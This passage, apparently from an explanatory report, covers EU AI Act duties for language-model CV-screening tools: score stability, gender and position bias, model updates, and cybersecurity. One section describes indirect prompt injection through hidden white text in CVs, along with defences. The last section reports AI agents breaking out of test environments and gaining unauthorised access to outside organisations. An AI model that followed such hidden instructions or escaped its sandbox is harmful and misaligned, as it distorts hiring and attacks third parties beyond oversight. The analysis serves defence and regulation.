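**Stability** is easier to measure because measuring it needs no human judgement. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same CV can get different scores. If an applicant's scores average 72 with a standard deviation of 3, the applicant has about a 25% chance of falling below the cut-off of 70 in any one run. Averaging the scores from nine runs reduces that chance to about 2%, but costs nine times as much to run.

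Averaging doesn't help if the score depends on how the tool maker words its instructions. Suppose an equally sensible wording lowers this applicant's average to 69. The applicant then fails in 63% of single runs and in 84% of nine-run averages, so averaging makes a doubtful rejection more likely. The tool maker should also test several wordings of the instructions, and CVs that present the same facts differently. Stable scores can still be inaccurate, as they would be if the tool ranked applicants alphabetically.

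The questionnaire includes a useful question about how the tool shows recruiters that the difference between two scores isn't statistically significant. Putting both applicants in the same band would be more honest than ranking one 14th and the other 15th.

The tool maker also needs the error rate for each group. Suppose an expert panel reviews past applications and picks 100 men and 100 women it would interview. The tool shortlists 93 of the men and 87 of the women, so it misses 7% of suitable men and 13% of suitable women. With groups of this size, the difference could easily be due to chance.

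Swapping names on otherwise identical CVs is a more sensitive test, because any consistent preference must come from the names. Rozado (2025, *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions*) gave 22 language models a job description and two CVs, one with a man's first name and one with a woman's, and asked them to choose the better candidate. Each pair appeared twice with the names exchanged, so neither sex had better qualifications. Across 30,800 decisions in 70 professions, the models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases.

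The order of the CVs mattered even more. The models chose the candidate listed first in 63.5% of cases. If a model always gives the same answer to the same text, this means swapping the order would change its choice for at least 27% of pairs. A tool that compares applicants in pairs should therefore run each comparison in both orders. The experiment forced a choice between similar candidates, so the effects would probably be smaller where one applicant is clearly better. When the models rated each CV separately, those with women's names scored only negligibly higher on average.

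### When the supplier updates the model

The tool shortlisted 180 of the panel's 200 suitable applicants. In its instructions for use, the tool maker declares that the tool finds 90% of suitable applicants, with a 95% interval of 85% to 93%. A month later, the model company replaces the model with a newer version under the same name. The tool maker hasn't changed its code, but it measured the 90% with the old model, which the tool no longer uses.

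A repeat of the test might look like this:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable applicants shortlisted | 180 of 200 | 172 of 200 |
| Men | 93 of 100 | 92 of 100 |
| Women | 87 of 100 | 80 of 100 |

The overall rate has fallen by only four points, to 86%, which is still within the declared interval. But suppose the new version rejects 20 people whom the old version shortlisted and shortlists 12 whom the old version rejected, so that the result changes for 32 of the 200. If the two versions were equally good, chance would still produce an overall difference this large about one time in five, so the test doesn't prove that the tool has become worse. The gap between men and women has doubled to 12 points and is now much harder to explain by chance.

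An update can also make the declared figure look better without improving the tool. Suppose 500 people apply and their scores average 60 with a standard deviation of 10. About 79 reach the cut-off of 70. If the new version scores everybody five points higher, the ranking stays the same, but about 154 reach the cut-off. The tool finds more of the suitable applicants, but the recruiter has to read almost twice as many CVs.

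*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* lists a new version of the underlying language model as a possible substantial modification. If it is, the tool needs a new conformity assessment, as it would after unplanned retraining. The tool maker should therefore pay for access to a fixed version and decide in advance how it will test replacements.

A fixed version only postpones the problem, since model companies eventually withdraw old versions. If the tool maker needs eight weeks to test a replacement and the contract provides for 30 days' notice, it will have to switch the tool off or run an untested model for almost four weeks. The notice period may be the most valuable clause in the agreement. An open model that the tool maker runs on its own servers avoids this because nobody else can change it, but the tool maker then has to fix the model's weaknesses itself.

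### Instructions hidden in a CV

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, and it can't reliably separate the two. Prompt injection exploits this by placing instructions in material that should contain only data.

In **direct prompt injection**, the person using the model types instructions meant to override the developer's. In **indirect prompt injection**, the instructions are in material that the model processes for someone else, such as a web page or an email. A CV with a hidden request for a high score is usually indirect injection, because the recruiter uses the tool and the applicant only supplies a document. The model reads the hidden request, but the recruiter sees only an ordinary CV.

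This falls under the tool maker's cybersecurity duty in Article 15(5), which covers inputs designed to make a model err. The questionnaire lists hidden white text alongside adversarial examples. Whether an applicant counts as an "unauthorised third party" is as uncertain as it was for the borrower with a doctored bank statement. The same failure can happen by accident. An applicant whose job is writing instructions for language models might quote some in a CV, and the model might follow them. Nobody has attacked the tool in that case, so the robustness duty in Article 15(4) applies instead.

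Testers can measure the weakness by adding hidden instructions to CVs that the panel would reject. If the tool shortlists 8 of 100 such CVs without the instructions and 47 with them, the attack has added 39 unsuitable applicants to the shortlist.

One defence against hidden instructions in a CV is to compare the text that the software extracts with what a person would see on the page. The tool should send mismatches to a recruiter rather than reject them, because some honest applicants use templates that leave invisible text behind. Another defence is to let the model extract only facts, such as years of experience, and have ordinary code calculate the score. Hidden instructions might still make the model report false facts, but a recruiter can check those against the CV. The tool maker can build both defences without access to the model's parameters, so it can't blame its supplier if either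 is missing.

### "Adequate" and "appropriate" protection

Article 55(1)(d) requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for a model with systemic risk and its physical infrastructure (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 55*). Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity for the hiring tool.

Nolte and colleagues consider whether "adequate" and "appropriate" set different levels. The two words most likely mean the same. Recital 115 uses both in one sentence about the model company's duty, and the French, Spanish, German and Italian versions each use a single word in both articles. All language versions of an EU law have equal authority. Still, in ordinary English "adequate" suggests a minimum and "appropriate" the right level for a particular situation. A lower standard for the model would make some sense, since its provider can't foresee every use, while the tool maker knows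 what its product is for.

The two companies' duties differ more in what they must protect than in the level of protection required. Recital 115 mentions threats such as accidental leaks of the model, theft and circumvention of its safety measures. Nolte and colleagues infer that the model company's duty under Article 55 also covers the AI-specific attacks in Article 15. Even if they are right, the model company doesn't have to guarantee that a doctored CV can't distort a ranking, because that also depends on the tool's instructions, its cut-off and the recruiter. If the model poses no systemic risk, Article 55 doesn't apply, and only the tool maker has a cybersecurity duty under the Act.

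Nolte and colleagues also find no robustness duty for general-purpose models, with or without systemic risk. Suppose the model scores CVs in Maltese less reliably than CVs in English, or makes errors when a scan mixes up two columns. The model company has to provide information about the model's limitations, but it doesn't have to correct them. The tool maker must deal with them, for example by restricting the tool to languages it has tested. Nolte and colleagues suggest the omission may stem from the political negotiations, as the first draft of the Act didn't cover general-purpose models. The omission is awkward because one weakness in a popular model can affect hundreds of tools, and each tool maker has to find it separately.

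### What the Code of Practice asks for

Model companies can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025, to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. Under its safety and security chapter, which covers models with systemic risk, signatories must define which attackers their security is meant to stop, including insiders and outside groups that don't work for a state.

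The most detailed measures protect the model's parameters, or weights, until the company publishes or deletes them. The company keeps a register of every device and location that holds a copy, encrypts the copies in storage and in transit, and gives access only to people and software that need it. It also restricts the interfaces through which somebody could copy the weights out, screens staff who could reach them, and has outside experts test its security. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anybody can download.

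Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among the first companies to sign the code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission in another way that they comply.

Securing the model's weights helps the tool maker indirectly, because a thief with a copy of the model could test thousands of doctored CVs until one worked, without sending the tool any suspicious applications. But it doesn't make the model itself harder to manipulate through a CV.

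### Models that attack others

Article 15(5) and Article 55(1)(d) are about protecting a system or model from attackers, not about preventing a model from attacking others. A model whose weights nobody can steal may still break into another company's computers. For the most capable models, that danger falls mainly under the duties in Article 55(1) to evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks.

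The two tasks overlap when a model can act. If the tool maker lets the model send emails and open other applicants' files, a hidden instruction in one CV could make the model send those files to a stranger. The tool would then have been attacked and used to carry out another attack. The remedy, as with the read-only database connection, is to remove access the model doesn't need, in this case to email and other applicants' files.

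The Commission's first known inquiries under the general-purpose rules are about models that attacked outside organisations. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), the AI Office decided that the documents both companies had volunteered were insufficient and sent the companies formal requests for information. The Commission has asked leading model companies, among other things, whether their models run in environments they can't break out of.

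Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the incidents because it excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks.
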